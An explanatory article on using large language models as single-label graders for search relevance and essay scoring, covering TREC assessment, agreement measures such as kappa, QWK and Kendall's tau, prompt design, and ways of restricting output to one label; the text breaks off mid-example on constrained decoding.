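# Large language models as graders that answer with one label: judging relevance and essay quality

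## LLM judges, relevance labels and essay scores: the background

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a text. The prompt, which is the model's written input, contains the instructions and the text to grade. In the simplest case, the model answers with a single label, such as the word "relevant" or the number 4. Search researchers use LLM judges to decide whether a passage answers a query, and education researchers use them to score essays. People did this grading long before models could, and researchers still evaluate the models against human labels.

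A complete call for a relevance judgment can be very short. The example below is invented but follows the pattern of the prompts in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) by Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues.

> Decide whether the passage answers the query. Reply with one word, "relevant" or "irrelevant".
>
> Query: how deep to plant garlic
>
> Passage: Push each clove into loose soil, point upward, until about five centimetres of earth cover the tip.

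The judge should return "relevant". If the passage is instead about how long garlic keeps in a cool cupboard, the right label is "irrelevant", even though the passage is still about garlic.

A call that scores an essay needs more material, because a score from 1 to 6 means little without a rubric, the written description of what each score stands for. The task below comes from an essay used as a case study in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Pupils had to write as a man named Luke and persuade others to join the Seagoing Cowboys program. The wording of the prompt and the shortened rubric are again only illustrative.

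> Score the essay from 1 to 6 for overall quality, using the rubric. Reply with the number only.
>
> Rubric: 6, an insightful argument, well-chosen evidence, hardly any errors. 5, an effective argument, mostly suitable evidence, few errors. 4, an adequate argument with some lapses. 3, thin evidence or loose organisation. 2, a vague position and frequent errors. 1, no workable position, or errors that obscure the meaning.
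>
> Essay: "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys" (the rest of the essay follows here)

The human score for this essay was 4, so a judge that returns "4" matches that score. Each level of the scoring scale is called a band.

Both calls are cases of pointwise judging, in which the judge grades one text at a time. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two texts and the label names the better one, or a tie if the prompt allows it. The term "pointwise" is current usage, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026); Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called it "single answer grading" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Grading 100 essays takes 100 pointwise calls, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. They also note that a pointwise judge may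 miss a small difference between two texts, and that its absolute scores are likely to move more than pairwise preferences if the underlying model changes. Relevance and essay grading mostly need a label for each text independent of the others, which favours pointwise judging.

The plainest reason to ask a model for only one label is cost. In February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel 10,828 pairs of question and passage for USD 111.90, or about one cent each. They cite an earlier project of similar scope that paid USD 0.25 per human judgment. The form of the answer also affects the cost, because providers charge by the token, a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes. Hong and colleagues found that with GPT-4o-mini, asking for one overall score took about 1,420 tokens per essay, while scoring each trait in a separate call took about 5,770. A checklist method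 in the same comparison took about 1,250, so asking more questions does not always cost more.

LLMs write one token after another, so a one-word answer is quick to produce. A bare label also leaves no free text to interpret. Faggioli and colleagues tried YouChat, a chatbot built into a search engine, which replied in sentences. They could still recover its verdicts, mostly by luck, since all but two of the replies opened with a stock phrase saying whether the text was relevant. But a bare label comes without an explanation, and Zheng and colleagues count explanations among the main attractions of LLM judges.

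### How TREC assessors label relevance

The usual reference for relevance labels is TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US standards agency NIST has run for more than three decades. Historically, most of the assessors who label texts for it have been retired intelligence analysts, according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), so they have professional experience drawing conclusions from documents.

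The lecture slides *Test Collections* describe the classic cycle. Assessors write 50 topics, each describing something a searcher wants to know. Universities and companies run their search systems over a fixed collection of documents and send NIST the top 1,000 results for each topic, a submission called a run. No one could read the whole collection, so NIST takes the top 100 documents per topic from each run, removes duplicates and puts the rest into a pool. An assessor labels the documents in the pool, and NIST uses those labels to score the runs.

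Assessors count a document as relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use information from it, according to NIST's *Data* (2000), a page on its English-language judgments. One useful sentence in a long document is enough. NIST records the judgments in a plain text file, where each line gives a topic number, a document number and a 1 or a 0.

Those older collections used binary relevance, with two labels, while many recent ones use graded relevance, an ordered scale. The TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2023 (a track is one of the conference's yearly tasks) had four grades, numbered 0 to 3: irrelevant, related, highly relevant and perfectly relevant. For measures that need a yes or no, the organisers count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*). The passage about storing garlic would probably get a 1 and so count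 as irrelevant. The 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches and then writes an answer from what it found, used five grades. The organisers split each long query into parts, and a passage's grade depends largely on how many parts it covers (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). A passage that covers one part gets a 2, one that covers two or three gets a 3, and one that covers four or more gets a 4.

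Several measures turn relevance labels into a score for a system. Precision at 10 is the share of a system's first ten results that are labelled "relevant". Average precision adds up the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, then divides by the number of relevant documents for the topic. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this value over all topics. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system puts them at ranks 1 and 3, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If a more lenient grader also labels the document at rank 2 relevant, the same list scores 1, the maximum. The common measure for graded labels is nDCG, which adds up the grades, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides by the total for the best possible order.

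Pooling leaves documents outside the pool unlabelled, and *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that scoring treats them as not relevant. A new system therefore gets no credit for finding a good document that every earlier system missed. Sending the new documents back to assessors is expensive. Faggioli and colleagues note that the pool for the 50 topics of TREC-8 held more than 86,000 documents, and that labelling them took over 700 hours and cost about USD 15,000. That comes to roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. An LLM judge that labels new documents for a cent each is therefore tempting.

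Assessors also don't always agree. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two further annotators relabeled every topic of the 2019 Deep Learning track. Agreement among the human assessors was low, but the ranking of the search systems stayed stable.

### How raters score essays

Essay raters using a holistic rubric give one score for the whole essay, while those using an analytic rubric score several traits separately, such as organisation and grammar. The ASAP essays, a set of American school essays that researchers have used for over a decade, come with typical scoring instructions, which *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces. These instructions cover persuasive first drafts that eighth-graders had 45 minutes to write. The rater reads each draft once and gives it a score from 1 to 6 for the overall impression.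 A committee of experienced readers has already picked anchor papers, real student essays that illustrate each score.

In high-stakes tests, two people traditionally score each essay independently. Siegert and Gu, in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment*, describe the procedure for a business-school admission test, where an automated engine could supply one of the two ratings. If the ratings differed by more than one point, the essay went to a human third rater, so a 3 and a 4 for the same essay were treated as acceptable disagreement. Raters also drift, slowly changing how they apply the rubric. Testing organisations counter this with calibration sets, which are essays that raters must score accurately to show that they understand the whole scale. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* studied how well that works with 46 experienced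 raters of the American graduate admission test.

ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* explains that the evaluation on the 6-point holistic scale already includes a score from e-rater, the company's own scoring program. Under an older arrangement, the machine score was only a check on the human score, and a second person scored the essay if the two differed widely. Rupp, Bridgeman and a co-author (2017) argued for the newer practice of combining the two scores.

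### From Project Essay Grade to prompted judges

Machine scoring of essays is much older than language models. The first system was Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page presented in 1966. It fed surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation into a linear regression that predicted the score a human would give, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). IntelliMetric and e-rater, both in commercial use by the end of the 1990s, took the same approach with many more linguistic features. These systems learned from essays that people had already scored, and they did well on similar essays but often poorly on other topics or genres. Later researchers trained neural networks such as BERT for the task, which improved the results but still required scored essays and a good deal of expertise.

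Search also had forerunners of the LLM judge. A re-ranker is a model that re-sorts a search engine's first results, and one of them, monoT5, learned to output just "true" or "false" for each pair of query and document. Meng and colleagues see little fundamental difference between a re-ranker and an LLM judge, since both predict relevance. A judge may therefore favour search systems built on a model like itself.

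After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a general-purpose model could grade from written instructions, with no training for the task. Faggioli and colleagues ran their relevance experiments in January and February 2023. That June, Zheng and colleagues published what they presented as the first systematic study of "LLM-as-a-judge", though they studied chatbot answers. Research on essays grew a little later. Li and colleagues found 65 studies that compared LLM scores with human ones: three from 2023, 31 from 2024 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025. By then relevance researchers had a standard tool in UMBRELA, an open prompt for grading passages from 0 to 3, and TREC had made relevance judging a separate task for participants.

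### Measuring agreement: kappa

Comparing a judge with people requires a number, and the obvious choice is the share of texts on which the two give the same label. Suppose a human assessor and a judge both label 100 passages. The human marks 20 as relevant, the judge marks 35, and 17 passages are on both lists. The other counts follow:

| | Human: relevant | Human: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
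| Judge: relevant | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Judge: irrelevant | 3 | 62 | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two agree on 17 + 62 = 79 passages, an agreement of 0.79. A judge that answered "irrelevant" every time, without reading anything, would agree with the human on 80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

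Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, the agreement expected if both graders used each label as often as they do now but assigned labels at random. In the example, both would say "relevant" for 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07 of the passages and "irrelevant" for 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52, so $p_e$ is 0.59. Kappa is then 0.20/0.41, or about 0.49, compared with exactly 0 for the judge that always answers "irrelevant".

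Kappa does not reflect the direction of the errors. Of the 21 disagreements, 18 are passages that the judge accepted and the human rejected, but kappa would be the same if the two graders swapped labels and the judge became the stricter one. The judge accepts 17 of the 20 passages the human labeled relevant (85%) and rejects 62 of the 80 the human labeled irrelevant (77.5%). Even so, the human labeled fewer than half of the judge's 35 accepted passages relevant.

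Kappa depends on how common relevant passages are as well as on the judge, so comparing kappas across data sets is risky. Based on counts from Meng and colleagues, about 15% of the labelled passages in the 2020 Deep Learning track were relevant, against 32% in 2021. A judge that correctly labelled 85% of the relevant passages and 77.5% of the irrelevant ones in both sets would get a kappa of about 0.42 for 2020 and 0.57 for 2021.

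### Quadratic weighted kappa

For essays plain kappa has a further fault, because it treats a 3 in place of a 4 as no better than a 1 in place of a 6. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. In the form that Hong and colleagues use, for a scale from $L$ to $U$,

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} Q_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(U-L)^2}$$

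where $O_{ij}$ counts the essays that got band $i$ from one grader and band $j$ from the other, and $Q_{ij}$ is the count to expect by chance. Take a scale with three bands, 100 essays and two judges:

| Human band | Judge A gives 1 / 2 / 3 | Judge B gives 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (30 essays) | 20 / 10 / 0 | 15 / 5 / 10 |
| 2 (40 essays) | 5 / 25 / 10 | 0 / 35 / 5 |
| 3 (30 essays) | 0 / 5 / 25 | 10 / 0 / 20 |

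Both judges match the human on 70 essays, and each assigns the three bands 25, 40 and 35 times. Both have an unweighted kappa of 0.55. But judge A is never off by more than one band, while judge B confuses the best essays with the worst 20 times.

On this scale, a one-band error has a weight of 1/4 and a two-band error has a weight of 1. The expected number of errors by chance is 48 of one band and 18 of two, for a total penalty of 12 + 18 = 30. Judge A's 30 one-band errors give a penalty of 7.5, so its QWK is 1 − 7.5/30 = 0.75. Judge B's 10 one-band errors and 20 two-band errors give a penalty of 22.5, so its QWK is 1 − 22.5/30 = 0.25.

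Squaring the difference between two scores removes its sign, so QWK, like plain kappa, doesn't show whether a judge is generous or harsh. It also assumes that the bands are evenly spaced, with the step from 1 to 2 as big as the step from 5 to 6.

### Kendall's tau, and what a correlation can hide

People who evaluate search systems often care less about single labels than about which system comes out on top. They score all the systems twice, once with human labels and once with the judge's, and compare the two orders with Kendall's tau. For $n$ systems without ties,

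$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. With four systems there are six pairs. If the judge reverses one of them, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

For scale, Faggioli and colleagues quote a tau of 0.90 from an older comparison of two sets of human judgments. Among the 63 runs of the 2021 Deep Learning track, which make 1,953 pairs, a tau of 0.90 would still leave about 98 pairs in the wrong order. Tau doesn't show which pairs these are, because each swapped pair lowers it by the same amount, whether the two systems are the best or the worst, and whether they perform almost equally or very differently.

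Tau is also unaffected by a constant offset, as are Pearson's and Spearman's correlation coefficients. If a judge scores every essay exactly one band higher than the human did, the order stays the same and all three coefficients equal 1, although none of the scores match. In their review, Li and colleagues prefer QWK to the correlations because a correlation measures association, which can be high when agreement is low.

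For ranking search systems an offset may do no harm, provided that it lifts every system equally. For a pupil it is a wrong grade. And QWK is only a partial safeguard. Its formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference}}{s_h^2 + s_j^2 + (m_h - m_j)^2}$$

with $m$ for the mean and $s$ for the standard deviation of the human's and the judge's scores. The human scores in the ASAP 2.0 test set of Hong and colleagues have a standard deviation of 1.01. A judge exactly one band too generous throughout (leaving aside the essays already in the top band) would therefore get 1 − 1/3.04, or about 0.67. On the scale that Li and colleagues use to interpret QWK, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "good" agreement. Subtracting the mean human score from the mean judge score would expose the problem at once.

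## What the prompt contains

A judge's prompt may open by giving the model a role, such as "search quality rater". It then sets the task, defines each label, presents the material to grade and ends with instructions on how to answer. Prompt writers can also add a fuller statement of what the searcher wants, a list of criteria, or human-graded examples. Each addition makes every call longer and more expensive. The effect on agreement with human labels varies widely, and some additions reduce it.

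### UMBRELA's prompt

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt a relevance prompt that Microsoft researchers had described for Bing without releasing reusable software. Their version has no role. It starts with the task, which is to score a passage against a query with an integer from 0 to 3, and it defines the grades almost exactly as NIST defined them for the assessors of the Deep Learning tracks:

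- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, though perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material.
- 3: it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.

A paragraph labelled "Important Instruction" then describes the grades again in different terms. A passage should get a 1 if it is somewhat related to the topic, a 2 if it has something very important about the whole topic plus some extra information, and a 3 if it deals only and entirely with the topic. These descriptions don't mention whether the passage answers the query. For example, if the query is "how deep to plant garlic", a passage entirely about planting garlic that covers season, soil and spacing but not depth would get a 1 under NIST's definitions and arguably a 3 under the added instruction.

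The query and the passage are followed by a list of steps for the model: consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent, measure how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these aspects into a final score. The closing lines allow only the score, with no reasoning, so the model never writes down its intermediate measurements and nobody can check whether trustworthiness affected a label. NIST's scale doesn't mention trustworthiness, so a model that followed the prompt by marking down a dubious passage containing the right answer would depart from NIST's assessors.

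The format is called DNA, for "descriptive, narrative and aspects". The name is a little misleading because in TREC usage a description and a narrative are texts that spell out what the searcher wants. UMBRELA's prompt includes neither, so the model sees only the query.

These details matter because other researchers have reused the prompt unchanged. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) used it with GPT-4o to label passages for 301 topics, and *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) tested it on other models.

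### The TREC 2025 prompt and its extra rule

The 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation replaced short queries with "narratives", which here means whole requests of two or three sentences. One is about the societal impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Models split each narrative into at most ten short sub-narratives, such as "athlete compensation issues", and people then reviewed the lists and edited them where necessary.

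Upadhyay and colleagues print the judge's prompt in their overview of the track. The prompt has slots for the narrative, the list of sub-narratives and the passage. Its 0 to 4 scale follows the human assessors' scheme, in which the grade rises with the number of sub-narratives covered. The model must count only the sub-narratives that the passage explains properly, not those it merely mentions. It should lower the grade by 1 if the passage has some extra information irrelevant to the narrative, and by 2 if it has a lot. The last line is an instruction to return only the score, with no reasoning "after listing answered parts". The model is not supposed to list any parts, so the phrase is probably left over from an earlier version.

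The assessors' scale, as the overview describes it, only counts sub-narratives and does not include the deduction. In one of the overview's examples, a passage on sport and society covers one sub-narrative and has the label 2, although it ends with three sentences of advertising for an essay-writing service. A model that followed the prompt would subtract a point for the advertisement and answer 1. The requirement for detail may cause a similar gap, since the assessors' scale uses the word "addressing" and sets no explicit bar for depth.

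Such a mismatch limits agreement however well the model reads. Suppose an assessor grades 100 passages from 0 to 4, with 40, 20, 20, 16 and 4 passages in the respective grades. A judge reads every passage just as the assessor did, but a quarter of the passages in each grade above 0 contain some irrelevant text, so the judge lowers those 15 by one point. The two agree on 85 passages and kappa is about 0.79, even though neither has made a mistake.

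The deduction can also hide errors. LLM judges tend to overrate, so a rule that lowers grades may bring the average label closer to the human one for the wrong reason. The rule will also lower some search systems' scores more than others'. The track's passages come from a window sliding over whole web pages, so they can easily include advertisements and other leftover page text. A system that retrieves more of these passages would lose points with the LLM judge that it didn't lose with the assessors.

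### Telling the judge what the searcher wants

TREC's traditional topics contain a title (the query), a description of what the searcher has in mind, and a narrative that often lists what counts as relevant. Collections built from search logs have only the query. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, tested whether a model could write the missing parts. Four open models wrote topics from varying inputs, which included the query and passages that people had judged relevant or non-relevant. The same models then judged passages with these topics in the prompt. The test covered the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, which have no human-written topics, and Robust04, an older news collection that does. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human grades for one of the judges, gpt-oss-120b.

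| Statement of the need in the prompt | Robust04 | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What TREC supplies | 0.56 (full topic) | 0.41 (query only) | 0.39 (query only) |
| Topic a model wrote from the query | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Topic a model wrote from the query, one relevant and one non-relevant document | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

A topic that a model writes from the query alone contains the model's guess about the need and no new facts, and it barely helps by this measure. Including two human judgments per query raises kappa by about 0.05, and showing more documents adds little. On Robust04, none of this judge's synthetic topics works nearly as well as the human-written ones because, at least for the newer topics, the assessor who wrote the topic also judged the documents, so the narrative records that assessor's own criteria.

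The choice of judge can matter more than the topic. In a regression over all combinations, replacing gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-30b as the judge lowered kappa by 0.065 and 0.075 on the two Deep Learning tracks, while adding the two kinds of example document to the topic-writing step raised it by 0.032 and 0.017.

Full topics also made the judges stricter. With the query alone, the four judges gave a label above 0 to 71% of the 2019 passages and 63% of the 2020 passages. With a full synthetic topic, the shares fell to 60% and 51%, still well above the assessors' 44% and 32%. Nearly all of the drop came from the narrative, the part that states what does and does not count as relevant. The judges also agreed more with one another, but reading the same added text could cause that without bringing their labels any closer to the searcher's own judgment.

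### Splitting relevance into criteria

A prompt can also break the judgment itself into pieces. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, had a model grade each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria in four separate calls:

- exactness, meaning how precisely the passage answers the query;
- topicality, meaning whether it is about the whole subject of the query;
- coverage, meaning how much of it deals with the query and related topics;
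- contextual fit, meaning whether it gives relevant background.

In a fifth call, the researchers gave the model the query, the passage and the four grades, and asked it for the final label. In a variant without this call, they added up the four grades and converted the total: 10 to 12 became a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0.

They then ranked search systems using the resulting labels and compared that ranking with the one from human labels. With FLAN-T5-large, a small model, Kendall's tau between the two rankings rose from 0.72 with UMBRELA's prompt to 0.87 with their method on the 2020 track, and from 0.86 to 0.92 on the 2019 track. With Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from 0.91 to 0.93 on the 2020 track but fell from 0.87 to 0.86 on the 2019 track. The method therefore seems to help a weak model more than a strong one.

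It is also doubtful that splitting the judgment into criteria is what improves the results. Farzi and Dietz tried each criterion alone as the final label, and with Llama-3-8B on the 2020 track, every one except topicality beat the full procedure (a tau of 0.91 for contextual fit, against 0.87 for all four combined). Those figures use nDCG over the top ten results. When they ranked the 2019 systems by average precision instead, the full procedure with Llama-3-8B had a Spearman correlation of only 0.35, while a plain yes-or-no prompt from Faggioli and colleagues reached 0.75. The extra calls produce four grades that a person can inspect, but they also made the procedure more than five times slower than UMBRELA with Llama-3-8B.

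Schnabel, Trippas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment*, split the relevance scale into two steps rather than splitting the concept of relevance. Their first prompt cut UMBRELA's definitions down to two and asked only whether the passage had something to do with the query. Passages judged relevant went to a second prompt with grades 1 to 3. For the binary decision, the shorter prompt raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.44 for GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, and lowered it from 0.45 to 0.43 for GPT-4o. On the full scale, the two-step method improved GPT-4o mini's kappa and its Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement but here penalises larger errors more. For GPT-4o, it raised alpha and lowered kappa.

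### Showing the judge graded passages

In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) tested whether putting judged documents directly into the prompt also helps. For each topic in the 2020 Deep Learning track, they added four relevant and four non-relevant passages, in random order, to UMBRELA's prompt and to a binary prompt from other researchers. The table shows agreement with the human labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with labels reduced to relevant or not relevant.

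| Model | UMBRELA, no examples | UMBRELA, eight examples | Binary prompt, no examples | Binary prompt, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 0.332 | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.533 | 0.527 | 0.546 | 0.575 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.498 | 0.528 |
| MiniMax | 0.463 | 0.468 | 0.485 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4o | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.395 | 0.425 |

With the binary prompt, four of the five models gained about 0.03 from the examples. With UMBRELA, the examples made almost no difference for three models, and GPT-4o lost 0.03. Ministral-3, the smallest of the four open models, changed by about 0.15 with each prompt, but in opposite directions, so it is worth testing examples with the exact model and prompt before relying on them.

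This seems at odds with the result of Keller and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b on the same track and gained about 0.05 from two judged documents, though the studies measure agreement differently, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable. One possible explanation is that a written topic turns the examples into a stated rule, while raw examples leave the model to infer the rule again in every call. Neither study tests this directly. Gienapp and colleagues do show that human labels can be far more useful outside the prompt. They trained a small classifier separately for each topic, on 64 judged passages, and it reached an alpha of 0.81.

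### Essays: the assignment and the rubric

A prompt for grading essays needs to include the assignment as well as the essay, if only because a model can't recognise an off-topic essay without it. It is less clear how much the assignment text improves agreement with human scores. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, included it in every condition and varied only the rubric, so the study doesn't isolate its effect.

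The experiment used all 12,100 essays of TOEFL11, a collection of English essays by non-native speakers, and four models from 2024. Each model scored the essays with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with no rubric, only an instruction to rate the response from 0 to 5. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, both rubrics gave a higher QWK than no rubric, but the full rubric never raised QWK by as much as 0.01 over the summary. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed, and its scores moved further from the experts' scores. GPT-4o-mini's prompts averaged about 500 tokens with no rubric, 620 with the summary and 990 with the full rubric.

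The design could hardly have shown the value of a long rubric, even though the results favor a short one. The collection records the experts' scores only as low, medium or high, so Yoshida had to reduce the models' scores to the same three levels, with 4 and 5 both counting as high. If the full rubric helped a model tell a 4 from a 5, the results would not show it. Anyone who needs all six bands would need to repeat the comparison on essays with six-band human scores. Yoshida also warns that QWK was only around 0.6 in these tests.

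### Essays: anchors and trait scores

Human raters train on anchor papers, which are sample essays that have already been scored, and a prompt can include a few of them. The most detailed recent test, *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026), had Llama models score transcripts of 1,001 interview answers by healthcare course applicants on nine criteria, each from 1 to 7. Without examples, the models scored too high. Adding three example answers, with scores at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, raised average QWK on one question from 0.215 to 0.363.

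The range of scores among the examples mattered, because using only high-scoring answers reinforced the generous scoring, and using only low-scoring ones left the top of the scale undefined. Choosing the examples most similar to the answer being graded also did worse, because most answers in the pool had high scores and so did the chosen examples. With four or more examples, the model's scores drifted towards the score of the last example. It is still unclear whether three is also the right number for essays, which have more specific rubrics.

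Huynh and colleagues raised the figure further, to 0.533, when they gave each criterion its own call. But they also cleaned up the transcripts first and chose separate examples for each criterion, so the separate calls may not account for the whole gain.

A model that gives each trait its own score may not be judging the traits separately, so the trait scores may not be more informative than one overall score. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined this inside 25 small base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They took strong answers from a Taiwanese English test and had another model damage one trait at a time, such as grammar. They computed a "direction" for each trait in the scoring model's internal activity from the difference between the intact and damaged versions. They then shifted the model's activity along one of these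 directions while it scored a damaged answer.

The grammar and vocabulary directions seemed to share one general control for quality, even in the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. When an answer's grammar was damaged, the grammar direction repaired its score better than the vocabulary direction did, but only by about 2% of the effect. The advantage should have been much larger if grammar had its own control. Larger models with instruction training may behave differently. A user can check by damaging only the grammar of some essays and seeing whether the other trait scores also fall. If they do, the trait scores largely reflect one overall impression, and a single holistic score would take less computation.

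### Two annotated prompts

The relevance prompt below is an illustration for the garlic query.

| Line of the prompt | Comment |
|---|---|
| You label passages for a test of search engines. | The role. UMBRELA does without one, so this is the first line to cut. |
| Give the passage one label from 0 to 3 for how well it meets the need below. | The task, for one passage at a time. |
| 0: The passage has nothing to do with the need. | A real prompt should copy the assessors' own definitions and add no rule that they did not have. |
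| 1: It is on the subject but does not answer. | A passage on when to plant garlic belongs here. |
| 2: It gives an answer, but unclearly or among other material. | This definition already covers extra text, so a separate deduction would count it twice. |
| 3: It is devoted to the need and gives the exact answer. | "Exact answer" keeps out passages that merely stay on topic. |
| Query: how deep to plant garlic | The searcher's words, unchanged. |
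| Need: The searcher wants a planting depth for garlic cloves in a garden bed. Advice on season or spacing alone is not an answer. | The optional statement of the need. It should rest on judged passages or on knowledge of the searcher, since a wrong guess here affects every label for the query. |
| Passage: Push each clove into loose soil, point upward, until about five centimetres of earth cover the tip. | The material to grade. For a given query, only this line changes from call to call. |
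| Reply with the number only. | The answer instruction. A model can still ignore it. |

The essay prompt uses the Seagoing Cowboys assignment, with placeholders for the long texts.

| Line of the prompt | Comment |
|---|---|
| You score school essays. | The role, which also tells the model whose writing to expect. |
| Give the essay one overall score from 1 to 6, using the rubric. | The task. It calls for a holistic score, to match human scores of the same kind. |
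| Assignment: Write as Luke and persuade others to join the Seagoing Cowboys program. | Without this line, a fluent essay on another subject could score well. |
| Rubric: (one or two sentences for each band, from 6 down to 1) | A short version is a reasonable start. The raters' full rubric deserves a trial if neighbouring bands get mixed up. |
| Example with score 2: (essay) | A real essay with a human score, from outside the set used to test the judge. |
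| Example with score 4: (essay) | The middle anchor, close to where most scores fall. |
| Example with score 5: (essay) | The high anchor. Putting a different example last in a second run shows whether the order sways the scores. |
| Essay to score: (essay) | The pupil's text with its spelling mistakes intact, because the rubric covers errors. |
| Reply with the number only. | The answer instruction, as in the relevance prompt. |

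## How the answer is restricted to one label

"Reply with the number only", the last line of both prompts above, is a request. A model can answer it with "2", with "Label: 2" or with a paragraph about soil. Whoever runs the judge must either extract the label from the reply or stop the model from writing anything else. The usual methods, from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
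|---|---|---|
| Ask for the label and search the reply for it | Nothing | The search misses the label or finds the wrong one |
| Cut the reply off after one token | A short reply | The one token may be "The" |
| Raise the scores of the allowed tokens | Nothing strictly, though other tokens become unlikely | An uneven boost favours one label |
| Constrained decoding, often driven by a schema (a formal list of the permitted answers) | An allowed label | The model might have reached a different verdict in its own words |

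### Asking for the label and parsing the reply

A parser is the program that finds the label in a reply. Simple parsers can pick the wrong label. A search for "relevant" also matches "irrelevant" and "not relevant", and a search for the first digit returns 0 instead of 2 from "On the 0 to 3 scale, this is a 2".

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, measured how much a model's score can depend on the parser. They asked models to solve school maths problems and end with the words "The final answer is". GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% when a program looked for exactly those words and a number, and 75.5% when another language model picked out the answers. Gemma 2 9B kept to the wording better, and its score rose only from 82.5% to 86.0%.

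Multiple-choice replies can also be hard to parse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) labelled about 2,000 replies to survey questions by hand. Plain string matching found the chosen option in 55% of the test replies, while a small language model trained on 1,000 labelled replies found it in 99%. A judge that mostly returns bare labels doesn't need a trained model to read its replies, but its operator still needs a rule for the ones that don't parse. If the judge adds explanations mainly to borderline cases, dropping those replies removes the hardest texts and makes agreement with the human labels look better than it is.

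### Cutting the reply short and biasing tokens

A reply limited to one token may still not contain a label. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Llama 2 models always began their replies with a space and that Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:". They therefore had to look for the label in the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma.

Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Some providers let users bias the choice by adding a constant $b$ to the logits of tokens they select, which multiplies each selected token's odds relative to any unbiased token by $e^b$.

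Suppose the first token is "relevant" with probability 0.30, "irrelevant" with 0.20 and "The" with 0.50. Adding a bias of 3 to the logits of both labels changes the probabilities to about 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05. With a bias of 5, the probability of "The" falls below 0.01. The two labels keep their ratio of 3 to 2 as long as they get the same bias, but biasing only one of them would skew the verdict.

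### Masking a one-token label

Constrained decoding takes this to the limit and blocks all other tokens. If $A$ is the set of tokens that can still lead to an allowed answer, the new probability of token $t$ is

$$P'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t)}{\sum_{a \in A} P(a)} & \text{if } t \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Masking sets the probability of each disallowed token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the example, the allowed tokens sum to 0.50, so masking doubles the probability of both labels. Now suppose that when the model starts with "The", it writes a sentence such as "The passage is irrelevant", and that nine in ten of these sentences end in "irrelevant".

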